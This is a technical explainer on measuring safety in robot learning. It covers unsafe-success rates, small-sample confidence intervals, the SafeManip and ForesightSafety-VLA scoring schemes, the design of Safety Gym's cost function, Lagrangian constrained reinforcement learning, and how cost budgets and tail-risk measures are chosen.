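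As with the summed cost, a robot that never moves gets a perfect score in a static room. This holds for every unit in the table except the rate per metre, which is undefined (zero divided by zero). Less extreme cases occur in practice. *SafeManip* reports an exploratory test that added safety instructions to the prompt of a robot-arm policy. With the ordinary prompt, the policy succeeded in 43.9% of episodes and broke at least one safety rule in 71.8%. A long list of precautions lowered the violation rate to 65.1%, which on its own would look like a modest improvement, but success fell to 6.9%.

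*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot arms, sorts every episode into one of four outcomes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. The following invented results per 100 episodes show why all four are useful.

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
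| X | 56 | 24 | 5 | 15 | 30% |
| Y | 8 | 12 | 70 | 10 | 60% |
| Z (never moves) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | undefined |

Researchers use the phrase "unsafe success rate" for two different quantities. The *joint rate* is the share of all episodes that are both successful and unsafe. The *conditional rate* is the share of successful episodes that are unsafe. If S stands for success and U for at least one violation, the definition of conditional probability gives:

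$$P(U\mid S)=\frac{P(S\cap U)}{P(S)}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(S\cap U)=P(S)\,P(U\mid S)$$

For X, the joint rate is 0.80 × 0.30 = 24%, and for Y it is 0.20 × 0.60 = 12%. Y looks safer by the joint rate even though its conditional rate is twice X's, mainly because Y rarely succeeds. The same reversal occurs in the VLN-SAFE results under blocking. ETP-R1 had a smaller unsafe share among its successes than OmniNav but a higher joint rate (21.4% against 15.2%) because it succeeded more often.

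Users can use the conditional rate to judge how far to trust a successful run, while operators can use the joint rate to see how many unsafe runs a success-only score would hide. Neither rate includes unsafe failures, which account for 15 of X's 39 unsafe episodes. If a paper gives the four counts, readers can calculate both rates and the share of all episodes with a violation.

Some papers build safety into the success rate. In *ShieldVLA* (2026), an episode succeeds only if the robot reaches the goal without a violation, and the average safety cost per episode is reported beside the success rate. Dong and colleagues also require an episode to have no collisions once the allowance is applied. This prevents a policy from getting credit for an unsafe success, but it merges two kinds of failure. The baseline without safety training in *ShieldVLA* scores as low as 0.08, and readers can't tell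 from that number alone whether the robot rarely reached the goal or often reached it after a violation. The stricter rate also can't be compared with an ordinary success rate. X, for example, would score 80% on the ordinary rate but scores 56% on the stricter one.

### Rare collisions and small samples

A test with no collisions does not show that the true collision rate is zero. If the chance of a collision is p in every episode and the episodes are independent, the probability of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence makes that probability 5%:

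$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 episodes without a collision, the upper limit on the probability of a collision per episode is 2.95%, so the robot could still collide in roughly one episode out of 34. After 15 collision-free episodes, the limit is 18%. It takes about 3,000 collision-free episodes to lower the limit to 0.1%.

When some episodes do include collisions, researchers can report a *confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook interval takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It fails when collisions are rare, since with zero collisions it has no width at all. The Wilson interval works better for small samples. With an observed rate p̂, n episodes and z = 1.96, its two ends are:

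$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

If 10 of 100 episodes have collisions, the 95% Wilson interval for the collision rate is 5.5 to 17.4%, so a policy with collisions in 14 of 100 may be no worse. Success rates in the physical trials of TANGO have the same problem. On cluttered routes, TANGO succeeded in 10 of 15 trials and the baseline in 6 of 15, with intervals of 42 to 85% and 20 to 64%. TANGO did better in these trials, but the result is not conclusive.

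Both formulas treat episodes as independent draws. Time steps within an episode are not independent, because a robot that is scraping a wall now will probably still be scraping it at the next step. Suppose a robot completes 100 episodes of 200 steps, and the only mishap is the 40-step scrape from episode A. Collisions then occupy 40 of 20,000 steps, or 0.2%. Treating the steps as independent gives an interval of about 0.14 to 0.26%, which looks very precise. But there was only one mishap, and with slightly different luck there might have been none or three.

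A better method, the *cluster bootstrap*, resamples whole episodes. The researcher draws 100 episodes at random from the 100 recorded, allowing repeats, calculates the collision rate, and does this thousands of times. In the example, about 37% of these draws leave out the scrape, and the resulting interval runs from 0 to 0.6%. If no episode had a collision, every draw would give a rate of zero, so the 3/n limit is appropriate instead.

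Episodes can also resemble one another. Li, Chen and colleagues ran five trials in each of three scenes for every setting, and a doorway too narrow for the robot will probably affect all five trials in its scene. A common approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per scene and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same scene. If ρ were 0.5, the 15 trials would carry about as much information as 5 independent ones. Adding scenes would therefore help more than repeating the same ones.

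### Two recent schemes for robot arms

SafeManip and ForesightSafety-VLA record more than contact. SafeManip checks whether events happen in a permitted order, and ForesightSafety-VLA adds up how close the robot comes to a limit and how far it goes past that limit.

The rules in *SafeManip* are formulas in *temporal logic*, a language for stating what must always, eventually or next be true. One rule requires that whenever the robot has grasped an object, the grasp stays stable until release. Software turns each rule into a small state machine that follows the episode step by step. On its own, the machine stays in its "violated" state from the first unstable grasp until the episode ends, so five slips produce the same result as one. SafeManip therefore adds a recovery condition to each rule. When the robot meets this condition, the machine restarts and can record another violation.

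The main score divides the number of violations by the number of *triggered events*, meaning the times a rule came into force. For the grasp rule, each grasp is a triggered event. The division is meant to avoid penalising a policy just because it gets further into a task and handles more objects.

The researchers ran seven policies on two sets of simulated tasks. On LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, policies with higher success rates had fewer violations per triggered event (correlation −0.99). On the more complex kitchen tasks of RoboCasa365, the correlation was +0.66. That result comes from only five policies and is not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that more capable policies are less safe there. However, the LIBERO pattern may not carry over to harder tasks.

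Failed episodes had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per triggered event as successful ones. But in tasks that involve plating and serving food, successful episodes had the higher rate, about 0.10 compared with 0.06 overall. Examining only the failed episodes would not have revealed this reversal.

Dividing violations by triggered events can hide the extra violations of a robot that retries often. Failing policies in SafeManip triggered more events per episode because they retried and grasped again. A clumsy robot might grasp a cup ten times per episode and let it slip once, while a competent robot grasps it once per episode and lets it slip in one episode out of ten. Both have 0.1 violations per grasp, but the clumsy one has ten times as many slips per episode. SafeManip also reports violations per episode, which reveal the difference. Its *coverage* measure gives the share of a task's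 rules that the robot triggered at all, compared with demonstrations of the task. A robot that stands still has no violations, but its coverage is near zero.

Lyu and colleagues give each hazard k a safety margin q_k at every step, for example the permitted force minus the measured force. A negative margin is a violation. A margin between zero and a small buffer ε_k is a warning, which already adds to the cost:

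$$\mathrm{CC}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,g_k\!\left(\max(0,\;\varepsilon_k-q_k(s_t))\right)$$

CC is the cumulative cost, s_t is the state at step t, T is the number of steps, and K is the number of hazards. w_k is a weight, and g_k is a function that makes the cost grow as the robot goes deeper into the buffer. A companion measure, *risk exposure time*, counts the steps on which at least one margin is below its buffer. It distinguishes a brief spike from a long period near a hazard.

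Suppose the force limit is 10 newtons, the buffer is 2 newtons, g leaves its input unchanged and the weight is 1. The scrape in A has a force of 6 newtons, each tap in B 9 newtons and the hit in C 50 newtons. A then has a cost of 0. B has a cost of 1 per tap, or 5 in total, and no violation. C has a cost of 42 and counts as a violation. This order is the reverse of the one by collision steps and puts the hard hit last.

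For the published tables, Lyu and colleagues normalise the cost and average it over episodes. Dividing each cost by the 200 steps gives 0, 0.025 and 0.21 for A, B and C. They also propose a single score in which a safe success counts as exp(−CC/T) and any other outcome as zero. On that score, A would get 1, B about 0.975 and C zero.

The order of the three episodes depends on the chosen settings. With a limit of 60 newtons, all three would have zero cost. When the hazards include both force and distance, the weights set how many newtons count as much as a centimetre. Normalising by the number of steps can also make a slow robot look safer. If the robot in C waited for 800 more steps after the hit, its normalised cost would fall from 0.21 to 0.042.

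The benchmark has 66 scenarios with hazards such as hot cookware and fragile objects. Even the strongest policy completed some tasks unsafely and had a noticeable safety cost. Changing the scene layout or camera image reduced safety much more than ordinary rewording of the instruction did. Weaker policies tended to fail dangerously instead of stopping in time, which agrees with the higher violation rates of failed episodes in SafeManip. A report that covers only successful episodes would therefore leave out much of the risk.

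SafeManip is better suited to rules about order, such as washing a tool after it has touched raw meat. ForesightSafety-VLA gives more information about near misses and severity, but without the underlying limits and weights, its cost is harder to interpret than a rate such as "0.04 violations per grasp".

### A reporting checklist

- To the collision steps and events that Pham's group asks for, add the share of all episodes with any collision, and give each denominator.
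- State whether an average pools all steps or gives each episode equal weight.
- Report the number of episodes in each of the four outcomes, and say whether "success" already excludes collisions.
- Add the distance travelled and the duration, or the coverage of safety rules for a robot arm, so that inactivity is visible.
- Include a robot that never moves as a baseline.
- Give the number of episodes and of separate scenes, with an interval calculated over episodes or scenes and never over single steps.
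- When there were no collisions, give the upper limit of about 3/n beside the zero.

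## Writing a cost function: the Safety Gym design

In constrained reinforcement learning, the robot learns from the cost function, so a gap in the function's definition can change the robot's behavior as well as its score. Many costs now in use derive from Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019.

### The five elements

Safety Gym places a robot in a small, cluttered arena in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The robot is a simple body that turns and drives (Point), a two-wheeled car, or a four-legged machine (Doggo). It must visit a series of goal positions, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals. Five kinds of element can produce a cost. The sizes below are the defaults in the published code (*engine.py*).

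| Element | Form | What triggers a cost | Does the robot touch anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Flat circle on the floor, 0.3 m in radius | Entering the circle | No |
| Vase | Loose block, 0.2 m wide | Touching the vase, or the vase moving | Yes, though the vase may still be moving after the touch |
| Pillar | Fixed cylinder, 0.2 m in radius and 1 m high | Touching it | Yes |
| Wrong button | Fixed ball, 0.1 m in radius | Pressing any button except the current target | Yes |
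| Gremlin | Block that travels in a small circle | Touching it | Yes |

A hazard is a painted patch of floor that the robot can drive over without resistance, because the code switches off its collisions. Hazards appear in all 18 constrained environments. They are the only source of cost in six of them, which are the easier level of the goal and box-pushing tasks for each of the three robots. Each of those six also contains one vase or one pillar that the robot can hit without adding to the cost. Their summed cost is therefore not a collision count, since a robot could ram the pillar for a whole episode and finish with a cost of zero.

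The code has three rules for vases. By default, touching a vase costs 1 per step. Movement costs 1 per step for each metre per second of the vase's speed, and the code ignores speeds below 0.0001 metres per second. The third rule covers displacement, with a threshold of 1 millimetre, but its default weight is zero. So if the robot knocks a vase away, the vase adds cost while it slides. Once it stops, it adds no more, however far it is from its original place.

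The vases are meant to represent fragile objects, but they are solid blocks that cannot break. They are also extremely light, at about 8 milligrams each if the density setting of 0.001 is in kilograms per cubic metre, MuJoCo's usual unit. Even if researchers logged the contact force, they would learn little about what would happen to a real vase.

Pressing the highlighted button earns a reward and pressing any other button incurs a cost of 1, so the cost of the same physical touch depends on the current task. For gremlins, the settings also include a cost for coming within 0.2 metres, although Ray and colleagues describe a cost only for contact.

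### One cost per step

At every step, the software returns a separate cost for each kind of violation and an aggregate cost. The designer can make the aggregate a sum or a single indicator. The benchmark uses the indicator, so a step costs 1 no matter how many of the separate costs are above zero. The following invented steps all receive the same score:

| What happens during the step | Elements violated | Speed of the vase | Aggregate cost |
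|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is just inside a hazard circle | 1 | – | 1 |
| The robot brushes a vase | 1 | 0.01 m/s | 1 |
| The robot knocks a vase away | 1 | 2 m/s | 1 |
| The robot knocks two vases away while inside a hazard circle | 3 | 2 m/s each | 1 |

The indicator discards the kind, number and severity of violations. Switching it off would keep some of this information for vases. With the default weights, a touch that sends a vase off at 0.5 metres per second would then have a cost of 1.5, and one that sends it off at 2 metres per second would have a cost of 3. Speed is only a rough guide to damage, but it would at least distinguish a nudge from a crash.

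An indicator is still useful because the designer doesn't have to decide how many hazard steps are as bad as one broken vase, and the total is easy to interpret. Every episode in the benchmark lasts 1,000 steps, so a cost of 25 means the robot was doing something unsafe in 2.5% of the steps.

Researchers can report the separate costs alongside the aggregate. ALF, a software library for reinforcement learning, reads seven cost signals from Safety Gym in addition to the aggregate cost, three of which concern vases. With these signals, researchers could report how many of the 25 unsafe steps involved contact with an object.

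### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to train a robot under a cost budget is the *Lagrangian method*, which subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. With J_r for the average total reward per episode, J_c for the average summed cost and d for the budget, the method works on this quantity:

$$L(\theta,\lambda)=J_r(\theta)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\theta)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

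Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy's neural network, and λ is the *multiplier*, the price of one unit of cost in units of reward. Training changes θ to raise L and changes λ to lower it. The second change comes down to a simple rule, in which η is a step size:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\big)$$

The multiplier λ rises while the average cost exceeds the budget d and falls while it is below d. Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.5, the step size η is 0.01, d is 25 and the last batch of episodes had an average cost of 65. The new multiplier is 0.5 + 0.01 × (65 − 25) = 0.9.

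Suppose a shortcut through a hazard circle earns 4 extra points of reward but takes 6 unsafe steps. Before the update, the shortcut was worth 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1 point, so training favoured it. After the update, it is worth 4 − 0.9 × 6 = −1.4 points, so further training pushes the policy towards the detour.

If the average cost then drops to 15, the multiplier falls to 0.8. After two more updates at the same cost, it falls to 0.6, and the shortcut again gives a net gain, now of 0.4 points. The method therefore gives the robot no lasting reason to stay well below the budget, so the robot tends to use up whatever cost the designer allows when unsafe steps earn reward.

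The multiplier also changes only after the robot has incurred the cost, so the average cost can overshoot the budget and oscillate around it. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun et al., 2023), a later benchmark, notes that the version of the method it implements has no theoretical guarantee of meeting the constraint. Because the multiplier applies to the aggregate cost, it penalizes every kind of unsafe step equally. The method can't make the robot more careful around vases than around painted circles unless the designer gives vases their own cost and budget.

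### The benchmark and its results

Ray and colleagues combined the three robots with the three tasks and two densities of unsafe elements to make the 18 constrained environments. The software rearranges the layout at the start of every episode so that the robot can't memorise a route. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with a budget of 25 throughout. The researchers ran every experiment three times, each with a different random seed, which sets the random starting conditions.

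"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" compares five algorithms. PPO and TRPO are standard methods that ignore cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a penalty for cost, scaled by an adjustable multiplier. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead calculates a new penalty at each update, using an approximation of how the next policy change will affect reward and cost.

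All scores are relative to unconstrained PPO in the same environment. The violation score counts only the cost above the budget:

$$\text{violation}=\frac{\max(0,\;J_c-d)}{J_c^{\text{PPO}}-d}$$

For example, if PPO had an average cost of 125, a violation of 0.593 would correspond to a cost of about 84 and a violation of 0.026 to a cost of about 28. The following results are averages over all 18 environments at the end of training, except for the cost rate, which covers all of training.

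| Algorithm | Return (total reward) | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

PPO-Lagrangian nearly met the cost budget but kept only 24% of PPO's return. CPO kept 78% of the return but removed only about 41% of the excess cost. This surprised the researchers, since the original CPO paper had found that CPO enforced constraints better than Lagrangian methods. They suspect that approximation errors kept CPO from meeting the budget in these harder environments.

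The average return of 0.24 combines very different results for the three robots. PPO-Lagrangian kept 35% of unconstrained PPO's return with Point and 37% with Car, but none with Doggo, even though unconstrained PPO had taught Doggo to walk and collect goals. Doggo met the budget, with a violation of only 0.021, but did not learn the task, so violation alone is not enough to judge success. Across all robots, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 13% of PPO's in the denser environments and 35% in the sparser ones.

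The paper's ranking rules favour a robot that never moves. Any agent that meets the cost budget ranks above every agent that breaks it, so the motionless robot outranks CPO, which breaks the budget. Among agents that meet the budget, one outranks another only if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. The motionless robot has a cost rate of zero, so no robot that incurred any cost during training can outrank it.

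Three seeds are few for results like these. Tomilin and colleagues trained every baseline in CRAX with 20 seeds and checked how the 95% confidence interval narrowed as they added runs. On average, the interval extended about 40% of the mean to either side with three seeds and about 22% with five. In two tasks, the interval at three seeds was too narrow because the first runs happened to agree. CRAX uses different environments from Safety Gym, and averaging over 18 environments should make the Safety Gym scores steadier than scores from a single environment. Chance variation between seeds could easily explain the difference between violations of 0.026 and 0.018, but the gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is too wide for that.

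Tuning may also explain part of the low returns. Ray and colleagues set the training parameters by hand and warn that the results are not the best each algorithm can do. On the box-pushing task in CRAX, three constrained methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, earned rewards between 25 and 34. Reducing one general PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised their rewards to about 81.

### The case for a separate cost

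Ray and colleagues argue for constraints partly because nobody can know the right penalty in advance. They add that a fixed penalty, even if it eventually produces a safe robot, does nothing to keep the robot within the limit during training. They also point to engineering practice, where safety work consists largely of keeping a system away from circumstances that lead to harm, and designers state such requirements as limits.

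Ray and colleagues also argue that there is usually a level of cost at which a safety requirement is met, and that reducing the cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. The budget marks this level. This reasoning fits a speed limit or a maximum temperature quite well but vases less well, because an episode with no broken vases is better than one with a few, even if both are within the budget.

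"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" rejects two other definitions of safety. Some researchers call a robot safe if its reward varies little or never drops below a minimum, but this mixes how well the robot does the task with how safely it does it. Others call a robot safe if it can undo all its mistakes. That is often a sensible rule, but it also forbids useful actions that can't be undone.

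CRAX provides some evidence on the fixed penalty through PPOCost, a baseline that subtracts the cost from the reward. PPOCost met the budget of 25 in seven of the eight environments at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest. PPO-Lagrangian met it in seven, eight and eight at the same levels. A penalty that was large enough for easy arenas was often too small for harder ones, as Ray and colleagues had predicted. PPO-Lagrangian's safety again came with lower reward, since it had the highest reward among the safe methods in only two of the 24 combinations of environment and level.

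Avoiding hazards does not always mean reaching far fewer goals. In one illustrated episode of the CRAX goal task, an agent trained with CRPO, a constrained method, drove around most hazards and still reached 31 goals, compared with 33 for an agent trained with unconstrained PPO.

### Cost rate and the claim of equal risk

Ray and colleagues use the cost rate, the average cost per step over all of training, to measure *regret*, the total cost of the mistakes a learner makes on the way to a good policy. They count early mistakes too because they expect more robots to train in the real world. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, a cost rate of at most 0.025 means that training episodes met the constraint on average.

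The main alternative is to count only the cost above the budget. CRAX does this with a measure called *cumulative violation*, the average excess during training as a fraction of the budget. The two measures can disagree, as in these invented training runs:

| Run | Cost per episode | Cost rate | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20 throughout | 0.020 | 0 |
| Unstable | 0 in half of the episodes, 40 in the other half | 0.020 | 0.3 |

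Cumulative violation detects the swings that the cost rate averages out, but it gives the steady run a perfect score even though every episode contained 20 unsafe steps. In CRAX's humanoid running task, it showed that three of the four constrained methods compared had exceeded the budget during training, although all four met it at the end.

The argument for counting all costs includes the claim that equal sums of costs typically mean equal risk. The claim is reasonable in that context because, with a budget of 25, the tenth unsafe step of an episode can do as much harm as the thirtieth, even though only the thirtieth exceeds the budget.

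As a rule for comparing policies, the claim needs stronger assumptions. Let n_k be the number of unsafe steps of kind k and h_k the average harm per step of that kind. If no two violations coincide, the summed cost C and the total harm H are:

$$C=\sum_k n_k,\qquad H=\sum_k n_k\,h_k$$

Two policies with equal cost C have equal harm H if every kind of violation causes the same harm per step, or if both policies commit the same mix of violations with the same severity. Otherwise their harms may differ widely. Suppose a hazard step causes 0.1 units of harm and a vase step causes 2. A policy with 24 hazard steps and 1 vase step has a cost of 25 and a harm of 4.4. A policy with 5 hazard steps and 20 vase steps has the same cost but a harm of 40.5, about nine times as much.

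Harm per step also depends on how the robot moves. A robot that crosses a hazard circle at 2 metres per second spends half as many steps inside as one moving at 1 metre per second, so it incurs half the cost. This is about right if the circle represents a toxic spill, because the exposure is half as long, but on a wet floor the faster robot is probably more likely to slip. An indicator cost therefore encourages speed inside a hazard, whether or not speed is safe there.

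The assumptions are most plausible in the six environments where hazards are the only source of cost, since every unsafe step there is of the same kind. They are least plausible where one aggregate cost combines hazards and vases, or hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons. Safety Gym doesn't model damage, so its published results can't show how large the error is.

### The objection that costs move the specification problem

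Someone still has to write the cost function. AI safety researchers worry that a reward function can look correct but lead to unsafe behaviour because it leaves something out, and a cost function can have the same fault. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constrained reinforcement learning "is simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". Alignment here means making a system behave as its user intends.

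They reply that constraints are compatible with methods that learn from people. If a computer can learn a reward function from human judgements, it can learn a cost function in the same way, so nobody has to write down every rule by hand. They also conjecture that separating "do"s from "don't"s makes safety rules easier to learn and reuse. A rule against striking people applies to almost any job, whereas a reward for assembling widgets is of little help in assembling something else.

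The first part answers the objection that costs have to be written by hand, but it doesn't show that learned costs would be correct, since human judgements can have gaps too. The second part is plausible for some rules, but the paper reports no experiment on it and leaves combining constraints with learned specifications to future work. Safety Gym's own wrong-button cost isn't easy to reuse, because it changes whenever the target changes. Similarly, a rule that a robot arm must not touch a vase would have to change if someone asked the robot for the vase.

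Hitting the vase or the pillar in the easier environments adds no cost, which is also a small example of the original objection. The designers left these collisions out of the cost function on purpose, but the effect on training is the same as if they had left them out by mistake.

### What later benchmarks kept and changed

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is one of three later benchmarks that build on Safety Gym's costs. It rebuilds the suite on newer software and keeps the hazards, vases, pillars, gremlins and button task. It also adds boundary walls, which produce a cost when the robot crosses them from the safe side, and speed limits for walking and running robots.

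The vase rules stayed almost the same. According to the *FreeGeom* page of Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, only the contact and velocity costs are active by default in the harder goal task, so a displaced vase at rest still incurs no cost. The vase in the easier task also still incurs no cost. For the button task, the documentation describes a short period after each correct press in which touching any button incurs no cost.

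The sources disagree about the speed cost. Ji and colleagues describe it as the size of the robot's velocity, which would make it a graded cost. The Safety-Gymnasium documentation page *Safe Velocity* instead defines an indicator cost for exceeding a limit, set at half the robot's maximum speed after training converged. Under the indicator, running slightly too fast for 25 steps adds as much to the total cost as running at twice the limit for 25 steps.

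Zhao and colleagues also based GUARD on Safety Gym but added drones, robot arms and other bodies. They offer eight types of constraint, and the features they consider important include whether the robot can pass through an obstacle, whether the obstacle can move and in what space it moves. They criticise Safety Gym for "naive contact dynamics", in which objects snap together when they touch instead of bouncing off. More realistic bouncing could change the count even for the same policy, since an object that bounces away is in contact for fewer steps.

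CRAX changed the cost signals the most. In its goal task, the robot meets solid obstacles and round or square hazard zones that it can pass through. For round zones, the cost grows with penetration, meaning how far the robot is inside. With d_i for the distance to the centre of zone i, r_i for its radius and w for a weight, the cost at each step is:

$$c_t=\sum_i w\,\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{d_i}{r_i}\right)$$

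In CRAX's Pathway task, a two-legged robot has to step between hazard zones, and the cost is based on the square of how far its foot enters a zone. The table compares these rules for a zone with a radius of 0.3 metres and a weight of 1.

| Distance from the centre | Safety Gym indicator | CRAX, goal task | CRAX, Pathway task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 m (near the edge) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.15 m (halfway in) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
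| 0 m (at the centre) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A graded cost shows the learning algorithm which direction leads out of the zone, and it penalizes a brief graze less than a crossing through the middle. It also allows more steps in the zone for the same total. A robot that crosses the zone through its centre at constant speed averages a cost of 0.5 per step under the goal-task rule, so a total of 25 allows about 50 such steps instead of 25. Tomilin and colleagues kept Safety Gym's budget of 25 but caution that absolute scores on their versions of the inherited navigation tasks are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium scores.

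CRAX also adds up the costs of different obstacles in the goal and box-pushing tasks. Touching two obstacles in the same step incurs twice the cost of touching one, whereas Safety Gym's aggregate indicator is 1 in both cases.

But CRAX applies the graded cost only to zones that the robot can enter without hitting anything. Contact with a solid obstacle still adds a fixed cost per step, however hard the impact. At the easiest level of the goal task, all 12 hazards are zones, so the reported cost includes no collisions. In the box-pushing task, the block passes through hazards freely and only the robot can incur a cost, so a robot that avoided every hazard but pushed the block through them would have a perfect safety score.

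## Setting the cost budget

Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning usually call a robot safe if its average cost stays within a budget, so the choice of budget largely determines which robots count as safe. The most familiar budget, 25 per episode, comes from the Safety Gym experiments, and researchers have since applied it to quite different tasks.

### Where the number 25 comes from

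Ray and colleagues set a budget of 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, which allows 2.5% of the steps to be unsafe. They call such a limit "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning a setting the researcher picks before training, and they give no estimate of harm to justify the number. The Safety Gym software supplies cost functions but no limit, because they think whoever designs the system should set it.

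Later researchers often kept the original budget of 25. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) used it for three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and Tomilin and colleagues made it the default for all eight tasks in CRAX. A shared budget helps researchers compare algorithms on the same task, but it doesn't make different tasks equally safe.

### What a budget of 25 allows

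A budget of 25 can mean very different things in different CRAX tasks. The table below covers six of these tasks at the easiest level. The two middle columns assume that each unsafe step has a cost of 1. The last column gives the average cost of PPO, the standard algorithm that ignores cost.

| Task | Steps per episode | Seconds per step | 25 steps as a share of the episode | 25 steps in seconds | Cost of unconstrained PPO |
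|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher Reach | 200 | 0.02 | 12.5% | 0.50 | 84.8 |
| Spider Lift | 500 | 0.05 | 5% | 1.25 | 59.5 |
| Point Goal | 1,000 | 0.008 | 2.5% | 0.20 | 100.4 |
| Humanoid Height | 1,000 | 0.015 | 2.5% | 0.38 | 20.2 |
| Walker Pathway | 2,000 | 0.008 | 1.25% | 0.20 | 15.0 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 2,000 | 0.015 | 1.25% | 0.38 | 1,153.0 |

The robot arm in Reacher Reach may spend an eighth of its episode in a hazard, while the humanoid in the velocity task may exceed its speed limit for only an eightieth. To allow the same share of unsafe steps, a designer has to scale the budget d with the episode length T:

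$$d_{\text{new}}=d\cdot\frac{T_{\text{new}}}{T}$$

Scaled to episode length, Safety Gym's cost budget of 25 per 1,000 steps becomes 5 per 200 steps and 50 per 2,000. Eckel's group also built a small test with 50-step episodes and a budget of 5, which allows 10% of steps to be unsafe, four times Safety Gym's 2.5%.

The control interval matters in the same way. A robot that rubs against a wall for half a second does so for 25 steps at 0.02 seconds per step, but 50 steps at 0.01 seconds. Scaling the budget is right when harm grows with time spent in violation. But if the owner cares about broken vases per errand, the permitted number should stay the same however long the errand takes.

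Discounting can change the meaning of a budget even more. Suppose each step's cost counts 1% less than the one before, a common setting in training. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a robot could behave safely for the first 138 steps and unsafely for the remaining 862 and still have a discounted cost just under 25. Tomilin and colleagues avoid this problem in CRAX by judging policies on the undiscounted total. If a paper gives only the number 25, readers can't tell whether it limits the discounted or the undiscounted total.

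In Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, PPO stayed below the budget of 25 even though it does not constrain cost, so meeting the budget in these tasks is not evidence that a constrained algorithm works. Strangely, PPO-Lagrangian still earned only about half of PPO's reward in Humanoid Height (2,793 against 5,230), with a cost of just 6.4. One possible reason is that training compares the cost per step with a limit of 25/1,000 = 0.025. A humanoid that falls over after 200 steps with a cost of 10 is well within the budget for the episode, but its cost per step is 0.05, twice the limit. Training may therefore have penalised early falls as if they broke the budget.

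### Two robots with the same average

Even with all these settings fixed, two robots with the same average can behave very differently. Suppose both average 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. Robot A could have 25 unsafe steps in every episode, while robot B has none in 39 episodes out of 40 and is unsafe at every step of the other.

| Statistic | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode | 25 | 25 |
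| Episodes with any cost | 100% | 2.5% |
| Episodes with a cost of 50 or more | 0% | 2.5% |
| Average cost over the worst 5% of episodes | 25 | 500 |

The worst 5% of 40 episodes are two episodes. For robot B, these have costs of 1,000 and 0, which average 500. Both robots meet a budget of 25 on the average cost over all 40 episodes.

A short test may also miss robot B's problem. Ten test episodes have a 78% chance of including no bad ones, and so giving a measured cost of zero. With 128 test episodes, the number used in CRAX, the measured average is below 25 if at most three are bad, which happens about 60% of the time.

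A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a high total. With Z for the total cost of an episode, m for the level that counts as high and δ for the permitted probability, it requires:

$$P(Z\ge m)\le\delta$$

With m = 50 and δ = 1%, the chance constraint rejects robot B and accepts robot A. With m = 10 and δ = 5%, it does the opposite, so the designer has to justify two numbers instead of one. The constraint also ignores how far an episode goes past m. When m = 50, a cost of 51 counts the same as a cost of 1,000. Small values of δ require long tests, since it takes about 300 episodes with no total above m to support a limit of 1%.

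*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction α of episodes, so it does take the size of the bad outcomes into account. It can be written as:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_q\left\{q+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,Z-q)\big]\right\}$$

Here q is a cut-off chosen to minimize the formula. For robot B with α = 0.05, the best cut-off is 0 and the result is 25/0.05 = 500. For robot A, the best cut-off is 25 and the result is 25. Many papers, including that of Eckel and colleagues, print a simpler formula that averages all episodes at or above the cut-off. That version fails for robot B because 39 of the 40 episodes tie at zero, so it would average all 40 and return 25, the same as for robot A.

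The drawback of CVaR is that most episodes contribute nothing to the estimate. In a batch of 40 episodes with α = 0.05, the estimate uses only two. Eckel's group tested an algorithm called WCSAC, which limits the average over the worst half of episodes. It earned the lowest reward of five algorithms on all three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and still finished with average costs between 42 and 93, well above the budget of 25. The test used only three seeds and ten test episodes, so it is weak evidence against CVaR in general, but it does show that a nominally stricter constraint may not produce a safer robot.

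CVaR is useful for reporting even if training uses an ordinary average. In the same experiments, CPO's average cost on the goal task was 42.6 over all episodes and 85.2 over the worst half. Since the second number is exactly double the first, the other half of the episodes must have had no cost.

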